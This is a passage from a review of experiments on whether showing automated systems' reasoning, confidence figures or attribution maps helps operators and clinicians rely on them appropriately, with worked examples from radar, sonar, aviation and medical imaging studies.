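Julia Wright and colleagues carried out two of the projects. Their report *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017) examines whether the amount of reasoning people see makes them complacent. In one experiment that Bhaskara describes, participants guided a convoy through a simulated city while an agent recommended route changes. The simplest message contained only the recommendation, a longer one gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area, and the longest added that the fog report was an hour old.

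Participants made slightly more correct decisions when they saw the reason, but no more when they also saw the age of the report. Bhaskara lists this experiment among those in which additional information worsened performance. The age of the report seemed to create ambiguity, because participants had to decide without the agent's help whether an hour-old report of fog was still accurate.

In another of the five projects, by Selkowitz and colleagues, people monitored an autonomous machine travelling along a route with obstacles. Their situation awareness improved when they saw its reasons and predicted outcomes, but not when the display also included uncertainty. Only this project measured situation awareness, even though the SAT model is supposed to work by improving it. The others showed that a display changed people's decisions, but not that it changed what they understood.

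*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports two experiments with displays based on the SAT model. Participants trusted the agents more as the displays became more informative, but adding information about uncertainty did not raise their trust further. This isn't necessarily a failure of the displays, since the agents may not have deserved more trust.

Mercado and colleagues provide the main evidence that displaying a system's reasoning makes people better at rejecting bad advice. Chan writes that four earlier experiments, including theirs, found improvements both when the advice was right and when it was wrong, but this overstates the evidence. Selkowitz and colleagues gave people no recommendations to accept or reject. According to Bhaskara, Stowers and colleagues did not report their results in full. Helldin and colleagues' total of correct classifications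 combines cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong.

### Newer research is favourable, but has a similar gap

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024) systematically reviewed experiments on how transparency affects people in safety-critical work. The review is part of van de Merwe's doctoral dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, which concludes that transparency is an important prerequisite for supervising autonomous systems safely and effectively.

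The dissertation also includes *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance*, an experiment in which van de Merwe and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret information from software that steers a ship clear of collisions and grounding. Transparency affected their situation awareness and task performance, but not their workload. Using navigators addresses a weakness of Chan's experiment, whose participants were unfamiliar with the task. But interpreting a display correctly doesn't show that a navigator would overrule the software when it is about to make a mistake.

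Zhang and Xu (2025) review 100 studies on transparency for autonomous ships in *Explainable AI for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*. They still regard opaque decision-making and poorly calibrated interaction between people and automation as key barriers to safe adoption. The studies cover interface design and regulation as well as human factors, so the total gives little indication of how many tested whether people relied on a system appropriately.

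A US Army aviation experiment suggests that a display's transparency may matter less than how people and automation share the work. The experiment varied both transparency and how tasks passed between the person and the automation. Voluntary handoffs improved the match between people's reliance and the automation's ability, and reduced the time people spent on unnecessary monitoring. Transparency alone did not significantly increase trust. Situation awareness was best when voluntary handoffs were combined with the opaque display, which suggests that showing more does not always help.

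Reviews of this research can also make displays look better than they are if they rely on overall accuracy. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time, and an operator accepts 80% of its correct advice and rejects 80% of its wrong advice. She makes the right decision 80% of the time. If a new display persuades her to accept everything, her accuracy rises to 90%, but she no longer catches any of the system's errors. Averaging many such results would make the display look effective and hide this loss.

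### A display can be irrelevant, slow or too persuasive

Showing a system's reasoning improves an operator's decision only if the reasoning is relevant to that decision. Lyons, whose model of transparency Bhaskara also reviews, describes a robot that locates emergencies by combining satellite images with readings from ground sensors. An operator who knows this can discount the robot's conclusions when she hears that someone has tampered with the ground sensors. A detailed account of how the robot weighs its images would be much less useful to her at that moment.

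Chan describes an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which participants did a surveillance task with an agent that showed the context behind its decisions. Seeing the context improved their performance when the task was demanding, but not when it was easy. The display may have helped with the demanding task because it saved participants from looking for the context themselves, which they had time to do when the task was easy.

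How much the extra reading time matters depends on the job. Seven more seconds would make little difference to an analyst with an hour to examine an image, but a Patriot crew with one minute would lose more than a tenth of it. Extra time on a doubtful case is worthwhile only if the operator can find something there that changes her mind. Chan's participants spent those seconds but corrected no more of the wrong recommendations than before.

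Workload is harder to assess. The pilots reported a slight increase, but the participants in most of the other experiments did not. The evidence is mostly people's own ratings after a short session, and Chan suggests that eye movements or pupil size might reveal effort that the ratings miss. An operator who reads the system's reasons for eight hours may also experience the workload differently from a volunteer who reads them for 20 minutes.

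Miller and Parasuraman, as summarised by Chan, see this as a trade-off that designers can't avoid completely. An operator can save effort by leaving more to the automation, but she knows less about what it will do. If a display keeps her fully informed, reading it may use up some of the effort that the automation saved.

Reasons can also make a wrong recommendation more convincing. This is the most serious of the three problems because it can lead people to abandon a correct judgement, whereas an irrelevant or slow display mostly wastes effort. The students who searched for camouflaged soldiers trusted their aid more once they had a reason for its errors, whether or not it deserved their trust. Later research on uncrewed vehicles similarly describes people using automated advice more accurately but also becoming more biased towards agreeing with it.

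Chan's figures suggest that if 30 of 100 recommendations were wrong, adding reasons to the Level 1 display would lead people to accept about seven more of the right ones and correct about two fewer of the wrong ones. This trade is worthwhile unless mishandling a wrong recommendation is more than about 3.4 times as bad as rejecting a right one. It could easily be that much worse when a navy is deciding whether a contact is hostile.

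The fall in corrected errors was not statistically significant, so the true ratio may be very different, and there may have been no real fall. With predictions as well as reasons, the fall almost disappeared. The ratio also depends on how often the agent is right. If the effects stayed the same but the agent were right 95% of the time, mishandling a wrong recommendation would have to be about 27 times as bad as mishandling a correct one before the reasons did more harm than good.

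### Matching the display to the task may remove some of these costs

Supporters of transparency can reply that these problems come from showing the wrong information or showing it at the wrong time. Chen and colleagues did not intend every display to include all three levels. They argue that in an emergency, an operator may need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome. For the radar contact, she would see "suspect" and "3 nautical miles away in 30 minutes", and could call up the reasons if she had time.

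Adaptive displays, which change what they show according to the situation, are based on the same idea. *Understanding automation transparency and its adaptive design implications in safety–critical systems* points out that an operator's workload can suddenly rise when something unexpected happens and she can't understand what the automation is doing. An explanation may be most valuable at that moment, even if it would distract her during routine work.

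Some of the evidence supports this reply. Rovira and colleagues found that context helped in demanding conditions but not in easy ones. In Mercado and colleagues' study, most of the benefit came from the agent's reasons, so a designer could leave out the uncertainty and lose little accuracy on that task. In the Army aviation experiment, the display's effect on situation awareness depended on how people handed over tasks.

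But these results show only that the value of information varies, not that designers can predict the right amount for a new task or that an adaptive display works better than a good fixed one. An operator also has to learn what an adaptive display leaves out. If the software hides the reasons for a classification when it estimates that she is busy, she may think there are none, or waste time looking for them.

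In the main experiments, Chan, Mercado and colleagues, and Stowers and colleagues all added each level on top of the ones before it. So none of them tested showing an action and its predicted outcome without the reasons, the combination that Chen and colleagues recommend for emergencies. Chan's results make this combination look promising, because the predictions seemed to improve judgement and the reasons seemed mainly to increase acceptance. But the predictions may have helped only because participants had already read the reasons.

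A display suited to the task would also have to warn of the errors the system is likely to make. Chan's agent failed because it lacked two sources of data, and its reasons described only the sources it had. A line reading "identification broadcast not checked" would have been shorter than the written reasons and would have directed participants to the panel where they could have found the mistake. Other systems would need different warnings. If errors usually come from a poor reference library, the operator needs to know which types of vessel the library omits.

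Researchers could test this by giving some participants the agent's reasons, some a list of sources it had not checked, some both and some neither. The agent would need to make some errors that are visible in its reasons and others that participants could detect only from outside information. Each participant would need to see far more than six wrong recommendations. If the list helped people reject more of the wrong recommendations without making them doubt good ones, designers would have a much better case for including it than they now have for showing reasons alone.

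## Does showing the system's uncertainty help people judge when to rely on it?

An operator who can't follow the software's reasons, or has no time to read them, may still know when to doubt a result if she knows how likely it is to be wrong. Take sonar software that marks possible mines on images of the seabed. Its designers could disclose three things:

- Average reliability is how often the software is right overall, for example on 83% of images.
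- Confidence in one result is the estimated chance that this particular mark is correct.
- Known conditions of failure are the circumstances in which the software often errs, such as a rocky seabed.

An operator can use these facts without knowing how the algorithm works, but they support different decisions. Average reliability helps her decide how much to depend on the marks as a whole, and confidence in each result helps her choose which marks to check. Known conditions of failure can alert her to errors that the confidence figures don't reflect, provided she can recognise those conditions.

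In experiments, people usually rely more on a result when the system shows high confidence in it and less when it shows low confidence. This improves their decisions only if correct results get higher confidence scores than wrong ones, and if they can do something useful about a doubtful result.

### A confidence figure has to match how often the system is right

Confidence figures are calibrated if they match the system's actual success rate. If software labels 100 radar contacts as 90% likely to be hostile and only 70 are, the figure is too high. An operator can't judge calibration from a few outcomes, so someone has to compare many confidence figures with known answers.

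Confidence figures can be calibrated and still not help an operator choose which results to check. Suppose two systems each classify 75 of 100 contacts correctly. System A gives every result a confidence of 75%. System B gives 50 results a confidence of 90%, and 45 of those are right. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 60%, and 30 of those are right. Both systems are calibrated, but only System B shows which results are more likely to be wrong. An operator with time to check 50 results could check System B's 60% group and find 20 of the 25 errors. With System A, she would have to choose at random and would find 12 or 13 on average.

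The Brier score measures both qualities at once. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the result was right and 0 if it was wrong. A lower score is better. System A scores 0.1875 and System B scores 0.165, which is 12% lower.

Confidence figures usually come from the model's own calculations. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) describes two common methods. A random forest, which combines many simple decision trees, averages the probabilities that the trees give. A neural network converts the values in its last layer into probabilities. Neither method guarantees that results marked 90% confident will be right 90% of the time. The paper's random forest was right on 90% of its training data but only 80% of new data, so anyone who judged it by its training data would have overestimated its accuracy.

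Confidence figures that were accurate in testing can be wrong in new conditions. Suppose a radar classifier gives 90% to bright, compact shapes because nine in ten of them were vehicles in desert tests. Over a town, metal roofs may produce the same shapes and get the same 90%, although most of the shapes there are not vehicles. Fog, rain or a replacement sensor could also change the data without lowering the figure. Even if the images look as they did in testing, the figure will be too high wherever targets are rarer.

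One remedy is to measure separately how familiar the data are to the system. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, used a skin-cancer classifier that gives each image a melanoma score and a "reliability score". The software calculates the reliability score by comparing how the network processes the image with how it processed similar training images. One image had a melanoma score of 98 out of 100 but a reliability score of 11, so an operator who saw only the melanoma score would have had no reason to hesitate. But the reliability score isn't the probability that the result is right, because a classifier can be right about an unfamiliar image.

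### Pilots with updated confidence figures had fewer stalls

The best-known experiment on confidence displays concerns ice on aircraft, which can cause a stall, a sudden loss of lift. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display and nine had a display that gave commands. Pilots with either display handled the icing better than pilots with no aid when the information was accurate, but worse when it was wrong. Wrong information did the most harm when it came as a command.

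McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether seeing an aid's confidence helps people judge when to rely on it. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that used a neural network to detect icing and advise on it. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw a continually updated display of its current confidence.

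The pilots who saw the aid's updated confidence had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. This is some of the strongest evidence for confidence displays, because the participants were experts and the researchers counted stalls rather than relying on ratings.

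The pilots may still have been unable to tell right advice from wrong. As Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) point out in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, many of the pilots said they rejected all low-confidence advice, including advice that was correct. Whether this is a good strategy depends on how low the confidence is. If there are only two possible responses and a pilot has no other evidence, she should reject advice that has a 40% chance of being right but follow advice that has a 60% chance, even if it looks uncertain.

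### Accurate labels changed what people accepted but not how well they did

Tatasciore and colleagues tested perfectly calibrated confidence labels. In their experiment, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, and software recommended one of them. The software was right 75% of the time. About half of the students also saw whether it was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and had learned in training that these labels meant a 90% and a 60% chance of being right. In every 100 missions, 45 of the 50 "highly confident" recommendations were right, as were 30 of the 50 "somewhat confident" ones, the same proportions as in System B.

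| | Students without labels | Students with labels, all missions | "Highly confident" missions | "Somewhat confident" missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted | 88% | 89% | 91% | 87% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 73% | 72% | 64% | 74% |

The students responded sensibly to the labels, accepting more of the highly confident recommendations, whether right or wrong, and taking longer over the others. But these changes cancelled out, and students with labels were no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones (d′) than students without them. In the same experiment, seeing more of the software's reasoning did improve d′.

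The labels could not have helped these students much. Under the standard model behind d′, a student of their ability who used the labels optimally would be right only about 1.5 percentage points more often than one who made optimal use of the 75% average. A student who couldn't judge the vehicles at all would gain nothing from the labels, because she should accept every recommendation, whether it was labeled 60% or 90%.

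A confidence figure is more useful to an operator who can't examine everything. The students had to decide on each mission within 25 seconds and had all the information they needed to check the software. An analyst with several hundred detections and one hour could use confidence figures to spend most of that hour on the doubtful ones. This use may be the best argument for showing confidence in sensor analysis, but the experiment did not test it.

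### People caught more of the errors with low confidence and fewer of the others

Behzad and colleagues tested what happens when the figures are sometimes misleading. They asked 272 people online to judge whether individuals earned more than $80,000 a year, using facts such as age, education and working hours. Each participant judged 40 individuals, and the AI's suggestions were right for 32.

One group had no AI, and another saw only its suggestions. A third group also learned that the AI was right 80% of the time, and a fourth saw its confidence in each suggestion. For the fifth group, the researchers trained a decision tree to find the kinds of people the AI tended to get wrong. This group saw how often the AI had been right about "similar individuals", for example 82.5% of the time. The figure was based on the conditions in which the AI fails, but participants did not see those conditions.

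People without the AI were right 78.0% of the time. Those who saw only its suggestions averaged 79.0%. The average was 79.6% when people also saw the overall figure, 82.5% when they saw the AI's confidence, and 81.5% when they saw its accuracy on similar people. Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without the AI, and they were barely more accurate than the AI itself.

The researchers chose the cases so that four of the AI's eight errors came with figures below 80%, which warned participants, and four with figures above 80%, which misled them. The table gives the rates the study's regression models imply for a 37-year-old who got eight of ten practice cases right.

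| What the participant saw | Followed right suggestions | Followed wrong suggestions with a low figure | Followed wrong suggestions with a high figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 93% | 61% | 85% |
| Overall accuracy of 80% | 95% | 69% | 88% |
| Confidence in each suggestion | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| Accuracy on similar people | 97% | 47% | 91% |

(The "low" and "high" figures appeared on screen only in the last two conditions.)

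Participants relied on the AI more selectively when they saw its confidence in each case or its accuracy on similar people, but they were selecting by these figures, which were not always a good guide to whether a suggestion was right. This participant would catch about 2.2 of the eight errors with suggestions alone, 2.3 with confidence figures and 2.5 with accuracy on similar people. Most of her improvement would come from accepting about one more of the 32 right suggestions. Overall, people in all three groups with information about the AI's performance followed its suggestions more often than people who saw only the suggestions.

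Behzad and colleagues conclude that showing people the system's accuracy on similar people calibrated their trust slightly better than showing its confidence, but the difference was not statistically significant. The figures would probably have helped more if fewer of the errors had come with a high figure. In System B, only five of the 25 errors come with one.

Participants' ratings of how well they understood the AI did not differ significantly between groups. So people can change how they use a system in response to its stated uncertainty without feeling that they understand it better.

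### Telling people about a system's limits can raise their trust

In an experiment close to real sensor work, warning operators about the software's errors increased their trust in it. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) had 70 students search sonar images for mines, with software that drew rectangles around possible ones. Half of the images contained a mine.

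The software classified 83% of the images correctly at both settings, but its errors differed between them. At the low setting, it raised false alarms on 6 of 50 images without mines and missed 11 of 50 mines. At the high setting, it raised 12 false alarms and missed 5 mines. The researchers told only one group which setting was in use and how many false alarms to expect.

Students who were told the software's false-alarm rate trusted it more than uninformed students did, regardless of the setting. The uninformed students became more willing to report mines at the high setting, while the informed students hardly changed. Knowing the false-alarm rate did not significantly improve students' ability to find mines. Students were worse at telling mines from other objects at the high setting than when they worked without the software later in the session.

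The informed students may also have received the wrong figure. For the high setting, they were told to expect false alarms on 24% of "the trials", but the software raised them on 24% of the images without mines, which is 12% of all the images. A student couldn't work out from either percentage how likely a rectangle was to mark a mine. At the low setting, 39 of 45 rectangles (87%) marked a mine, compared with 45 of 57 (79%) at the high setting. Images without a rectangle were free of mines 80% of the time at the low setting and 88% at the high one. A student who knew this could have checked the rectangles more carefully at the high setting and the unmarked images more carefully at the low one.

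Knocton and colleagues suggest telling people in future experiments how often the software's alerts are right. For a real crew, that figure would have to reflect how rare mines are at sea.

Ventura and colleagues tested a warning about a specific weakness in the skin-cancer classifier. They showed 15 of its results to 418 people in the UK. Beforehand, some saw no examples of its results, while others saw high-confidence examples, low-confidence examples or both. A final group saw both and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the result.

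People who received this warning rated their trust in the individual results at about 73 out of 100 on average, compared with 67 for people who saw no examples. Ventura and colleagues also compared the ratings with several measures of the classifier's performance. The warning significantly affected how closely trust matched performance for only half of these measures, so they consider their hypothesis only partly confirmed. Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, perhaps because participants never learned the true diagnoses.

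The experiment can't show whether the warning improved reliance. Participants rated the classifier's results but did not have to act on them. The main analyses also averaged each person's ratings across all 15 cases, so they can't show whether a participant trusted correct results more than incorrect ones.

Driving simulators let researchers observe behaviour as well as collect ratings. In *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023) had people drive a partly automated car whose automation sometimes stopped working without warning. Some drivers had an interface that indicated the automation's limits through several senses, and others had a basic visual display. The multisensory interface encouraged an appropriate level of attention, helped drivers keep track of what the automation was doing and raised their trust, but these effects depended on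 the driving context. Drivers, like signallers, can see for themselves the conditions in which the automation is operating.

Trust was higher in these experiments, as it was when Dzindolet and colleagues gave students a reason for their aid's errors. Knowing about a weakness may make the system's other results seem more dependable, or its designers more honest. An organisation therefore can't assume that giving operators a list of the system's weaknesses will make them more careful.

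### Misread probabilities are only part of the problem

People are bad at reasoning with probabilities, which is a common objection to confidence displays. Behzad and colleagues cite research, such as the icing experiment and a 2013 driving study by Helldin and colleagues, suggesting that other ways of showing uncertainty can calibrate trust better. If misreading were the main problem, a better format should solve it.

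Experiments on formats for showing uncertainty have had mixed results. Tatasciore and colleagues describe studies by Wiczorek and Manzey in which graded alarms, such as "ok", "potentially too high" and "too high", worked better than alarms with only two states. They also describe experiments by Bartlett and McCarley in which people judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots, helped by an automated aid that showed its certainty level as a numerical rating, a likelihood ratio such as 39:1 or a percentage. None of these formats improved how people used the aid. Ingram (2023) tested confidence displays of varying complexity with an image classifier in the thesis *Calibrating Trust Between Humans and Artificial Intelligence Systems*, and describes its results as inconclusive.

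People lose some of the information in a probability they are shown. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)* tested a tool that shows the probability of hazardous weather along a flight path. Users' Brier score, a measure of how accurate probability estimates are, was 41% better with the most accurate version than with no tool, but only 7% better with a version closer to the accuracy of current forecasts. Users' estimates remained much less well calibrated than the tool's. The study suggests trying other formats and training people to use such tools.

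That gives designers a reason to improve both the forecasts and how they present them. But misreading can't explain why the students with calibrated labels did no better than the others. They understood which label meant a riskier recommendation and acted accordingly, but they had no way to tell which of those recommendations were wrong.

### An operator may not act on a warning she can see

Confidence displays also fail if operators don't change their behaviour when the displayed confidence falls. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, had people look for potholes with a simulated drone that could inspect the road automatically. When the weather turned bad, the view became obviously worse, sound effects marked the change and an indicator showed a large drop in the drone's reliability. People who had only the indicator kept using automatic inspection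 about as much as before, although they would have done better inspecting the road themselves.

Other groups also received a prompt when their behaviour suggested that their trust no longer matched the drone's reliability. They were better at telling potholes from intact road in the bad weather, although their overall accuracy was not significantly higher. Prompts may also take less effort to use than a permanent display. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* notes that continually watching such information can increase an operator's workload.

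To prompt an operator at the right moment, software needs an accurate estimate of its own reliability and a rough estimate of how well the operator would do without it. In Okamura and Yamada's experiment, the system's estimate of its reliability fell when the weather changed. But if a radar classifier's confidence stayed at 90% over an unfamiliar town, the same kind of prompt could encourage an analyst who rightly doubted its detections to rely on them more.

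## Do explanations of machine-learned classifiers improve decisions?

A picture of which parts of an image produced a radar classifier's score might show an analyst that the classifier is responding to metal roofs, which a high confidence figure would not reveal. Developers can compute such pictures for almost any neural network, and researchers have tested whether these and other explanations help people decide. People with explanations have mostly been more accurate when the software was right. The explanations have done little to help people reject wrong advice, and one experiment suggests that a fluent explanation can make this harder.

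### An attribution map shows where a classifier responded

Occlusion is the simplest way to make one of these pictures, which are called attribution maps. It hides one patch of the image at a time and records how far the classifier's score falls. A large fall means the patch mattered.

Suppose a network gives a radar image a score of 0.90 for "tank". A developer divides the image into four patches, covers one patch at a time with radar texture typical of the surrounding ground, and reruns the network each time.

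| Hidden patch | New score | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Patch 2 matters most, so it is the brightest on the map, followed by patch 4. A real map uses many more patches and looks like a heat map laid over the image.

Suppose that patch 4 contains the tank and patch 2 contains its shadow, the dark area behind the tank that the radar pulse couldn't reach. The map shows that the network responded more to the shadow than to the tank, but not whether that response was sound. It may well have been, because a shadow's outline depends on the height and shape of the vehicle. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) cites an experiment in which shadows alone were enough to classify 77.0% of vehicles correctly. But the network may instead have learned how dark the shadows looked against the grass at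 one test site. The map could look the same in either case. To find out which is true, the developer would need to keep the shadow's outline, change the ground around it and see whether the score drops.

The result also depends on what covers the patch. Many methods use black, but a radar shadow is already nearly black, so covering it would change almost nothing. The fall for patch 2 might then shrink from 0.50 to nearly zero, and the same network would seem to depend mainly on the tank. Bauer and colleagues warn of this problem with many of the nine methods they tried on radar images.

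Hiding one patch at a time can also miss duplicated information. Suppose a network gives a score of 0.90 if it receives the tank, the ground around it, or both, and 0.10 if it receives neither. Hiding only the tank or only the ground leaves the score at 0.90, so the map is blank. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this by averaging how much each region adds to the score over every possible order of revealing the regions. The tank and the ground each add 0.80 if revealed first and nothing if revealed second, so each has a Shapley value of 0.40.

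### Radar classifiers often use the ground around the vehicle

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, used Shapley values to measure how much each region of a radar image contributed to the output of eight classification networks. The networks classify the ten types of military vehicle in MSTAR, a public set of radar images from the 1990s. The regions were the vehicle, its shadow and the clutter, which is the radar return from the surrounding ground. They masked regions with noise instead of black because blacking out the shadow, which is already dark, would barely change the image.

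Clutter made up between 27% and 50% of the total contribution, although the ground should be no help in identifying the vehicle standing on it. The network with the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, also had the largest share from clutter, at 49.7%, and only 27.4% from the vehicle. The researchers traced part of the problem to brightness. The contrast between vehicle and ground differed from one type of vehicle to another but was similar in the training and test images, so a network could use it to classify both sets correctly. When the researchers evened out this contrast, the contribution of clutter fell, but the larger networks still used the clutter's texture.

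Bauer and colleagues trained six networks on simulated images of military vehicles and tested them on real ones. Their maps were more reassuring, with most highlighting the vehicle more than its shadow or the background. Because the training images were simulated, the networks may have had less opportunity to learn the ground at a particular test site. The comparison with the shadow is less reliable, because several of the methods covered parts of the image in black, which changes an already dark shadow very little. Other attribution studies find that shadows matter. The maps in *IRASNet* (2024) showed networks responding strongly to the ends of shadows, and *Manifold-based Shapley for SAR Recognization Network Explanation* (2024) reports that both shadows and spots of interference affect decisions.

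Shaya measured the effect of the background without using maps. One test blanked out the middle of every MSTAR image, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained on these frames identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. For ATRNet-STAR, a newer set with 40 types of civilian vehicle in several scenes, accuracy in a similar test was 63.3%, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

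These figures show that the background reveals a vehicle's class, but Shaya trained separate networks on the frames, so a network given the whole image may not use the background. A test on new scenes gives better evidence that it does. Networks trained on whole images from two simple scenes classified only 22.8% of vehicles correctly in three cluttered scenes, while networks given only a square around each vehicle classified 30.8% correctly. The extra ground made the results worse, so the networks were probably using it. Even the squares contained a good deal of ground, since they were 80 pixels wide and the typical vehicle fitted in a 45-pixel box.

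Even an analyst who knew all this would find an explanation map hard to use. A network that responds to the ground is often right in terrain like that in its training images, so a map that highlights gravel is a poor reason to reject its result there. It is a good reason for doubt in a new region. To tell which case applies, she has to know where the training images came from, which the map doesn't show.

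### Some maps hardly depend on the network

A map can also misrepresent the network. Bauer and colleagues describe several tests for this:

- A faithfulness test hides groups of pixels and checks whether the score falls furthest when the hidden pixels are those the map marked as important.
- A robustness test changes the image slightly. The map should hardly change.
- A randomisation test checks whether the map depends on what the network has learned, for example by changing the network's weights. The map should then change too.

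Some popular methods do badly on the last of these. Bauer and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Adebayo and others, which found that these methods produce maps that depend on neither the network's weights nor its training data. Such a map might trace a tank's outline but contain no information about why the network classified it as a tank. The analyst probably wouldn't notice, because the map would highlight what she expected.

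The radar results also varied with the method. Maps made by feature ablation, a close relative of occlusion, seemed faithful for all six networks, but maps made by deconvolution, which runs the network's calculations roughly in reverse, seemed faithful for only two. Bauer and colleagues concluded that no method was clearly the best and recommended using several and testing each. A developer can do this, but an analyst doesn't have time to do it while checking several hundred images in an hour.

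Faithfulness tests can also mislead, because an image with a hole in it is unlike anything in the training data. The score may fall because the image is strange rather than because the hidden part mattered. Shaya cites an experiment by Belloni and others in which removing the clutter cut a trained classifier's accuracy from 98% to 33%, almost as low as the 27% they got by masking the vehicle. But Shaya's own networks, trained and tested on only a square around the vehicle, reached 98.5% on MSTAR. Some of the fall in the Belloni experiment may therefore have occurred because the images were unfamiliar to the classifier.

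Even a perfectly faithful map may not reveal an error. Bauer and colleagues, drawing on the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, note that the maps for correct and incorrect classifications can look much alike. If a network misclassifies a truck as a tank because of a bright reflection from the cab, the map highlights the vehicle, as it would for a real tank. An analyst can catch errors from the map only when the network has used something she knows is irrelevant.

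### Heat maps did not protect clinicians from a biased model

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) that tested whether clinicians catch such errors. In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included chest X-rays, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

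Each clinician was to judge two cases without AI, three with an ordinary model and three with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. For example, one biased model rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of what the model had used. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The reported changes from that baseline give these accuracies:

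| | AI rating only | AI rating and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The heat maps seemed to help by about two percentage points when the model was biased, but this difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even a gain of 7.2 points would not have made up for the 11.3 points that clinicians lost by using the biased model.

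The heat maps did reveal the bias. On the X-ray of one patient who did not have pneumonia, the biased model's map highlighted bone, which reveals age, and areas outside the lungs. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia anyway. To avoid the mistake, a clinician had to know that the colours marked what the model had used, notice that they lay outside the lungs, infer that the model's rating was worthless for this patient, and diagnose the patient without it. An analyst whose map highlighted the gravel around a vehicle would have to take much the same steps.

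### Boxes on X-rays helped when the advice was right

The form of an explanation also matters. In a 2022 experiment, 220 physicians in the United States, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice that was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. Some physicians saw a local explanation, a box around the part of the X-ray that supposedly led to the advice. Others saw an example-based explanation, a typical X-ray of the suggested condition to compare with the patient's.

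| | Box on the X-ray | Example for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 s | 22.7 s |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 s | 23.5 s |

The boxes clearly improved accuracy when the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, physicians given either explanation were right only about a quarter of the time, much like the less experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment. The small difference between the explanations when the advice was wrong could be due to chance. But each physician saw only two wrong suggestions, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

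When three of every four suggestions are right, these rates give an overall accuracy of about 75.5% with boxes and 70.5% with examples. The boxes' advantage comes entirely from cases where the advice was right. Physicians with boxes also moved towards the AI's answer more quickly, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers call this "simple trust", or reliance without verification.

A box can also make the advice easier to check, so a quick decision isn't necessarily careless. When the advice correctly reported a broken rib, 64% of physicians with a box gave the right diagnosis, compared with 46% of those with an example, which was a picture of someone else's broken rib. Only the box showed them where to look for the fracture.

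A real system might do worse, because radiologists prepared the boxes and examples by hand to imitate a high-performing system, whereas a computed map can be blurred or unfaithful. Every physician saw some kind of explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either of the two kinds is better than none.

### Overall accuracy can look more favourable

Other medical experiments have compared AI with and without explanations, but their main results combine cases where the AI's advice was right with cases where it was wrong. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists examined 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Their balanced accuracy, which weights diseased and healthy images equally, was 79.1% with unexplained AI and 83.8% with explained AI. Both groups identified 90.4% of the diseased images, so the improvement must have come from the healthy ones.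 Radiologists correctly cleared about 77% of those with explanations and 68% without. That would spare patients unnecessary follow-up, but it doesn't show whether explanations helped radiologists spot more of the AI's mistakes.

The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a less favourable result. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans unaided, then with an AI's prediction, then with both the prediction and an attribution map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and to 88.5% when the map was added. The gain from the map was not statistically significant, and it could be due to practice because the map always came last. The review rated only eight of its included studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

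Much of the remaining medical evidence concerns trust, but trust ratings can't show whether the AI deserved to be trusted. Of seven imaging studies in the review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, four associated explanations with higher trust, two found little or no effect, and one was inconclusive.

Interviews with users of cancer-staging software suggest that the explanation people trust most may not be the best for finding errors. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, users most trusted the explanation that resembled clinical reasoning. A different explanation let them find errors by checking individual lesions, but they couldn't use it to judge how the software had reached the overall stage.

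### Explanations of drone alerts increased agreement with the software

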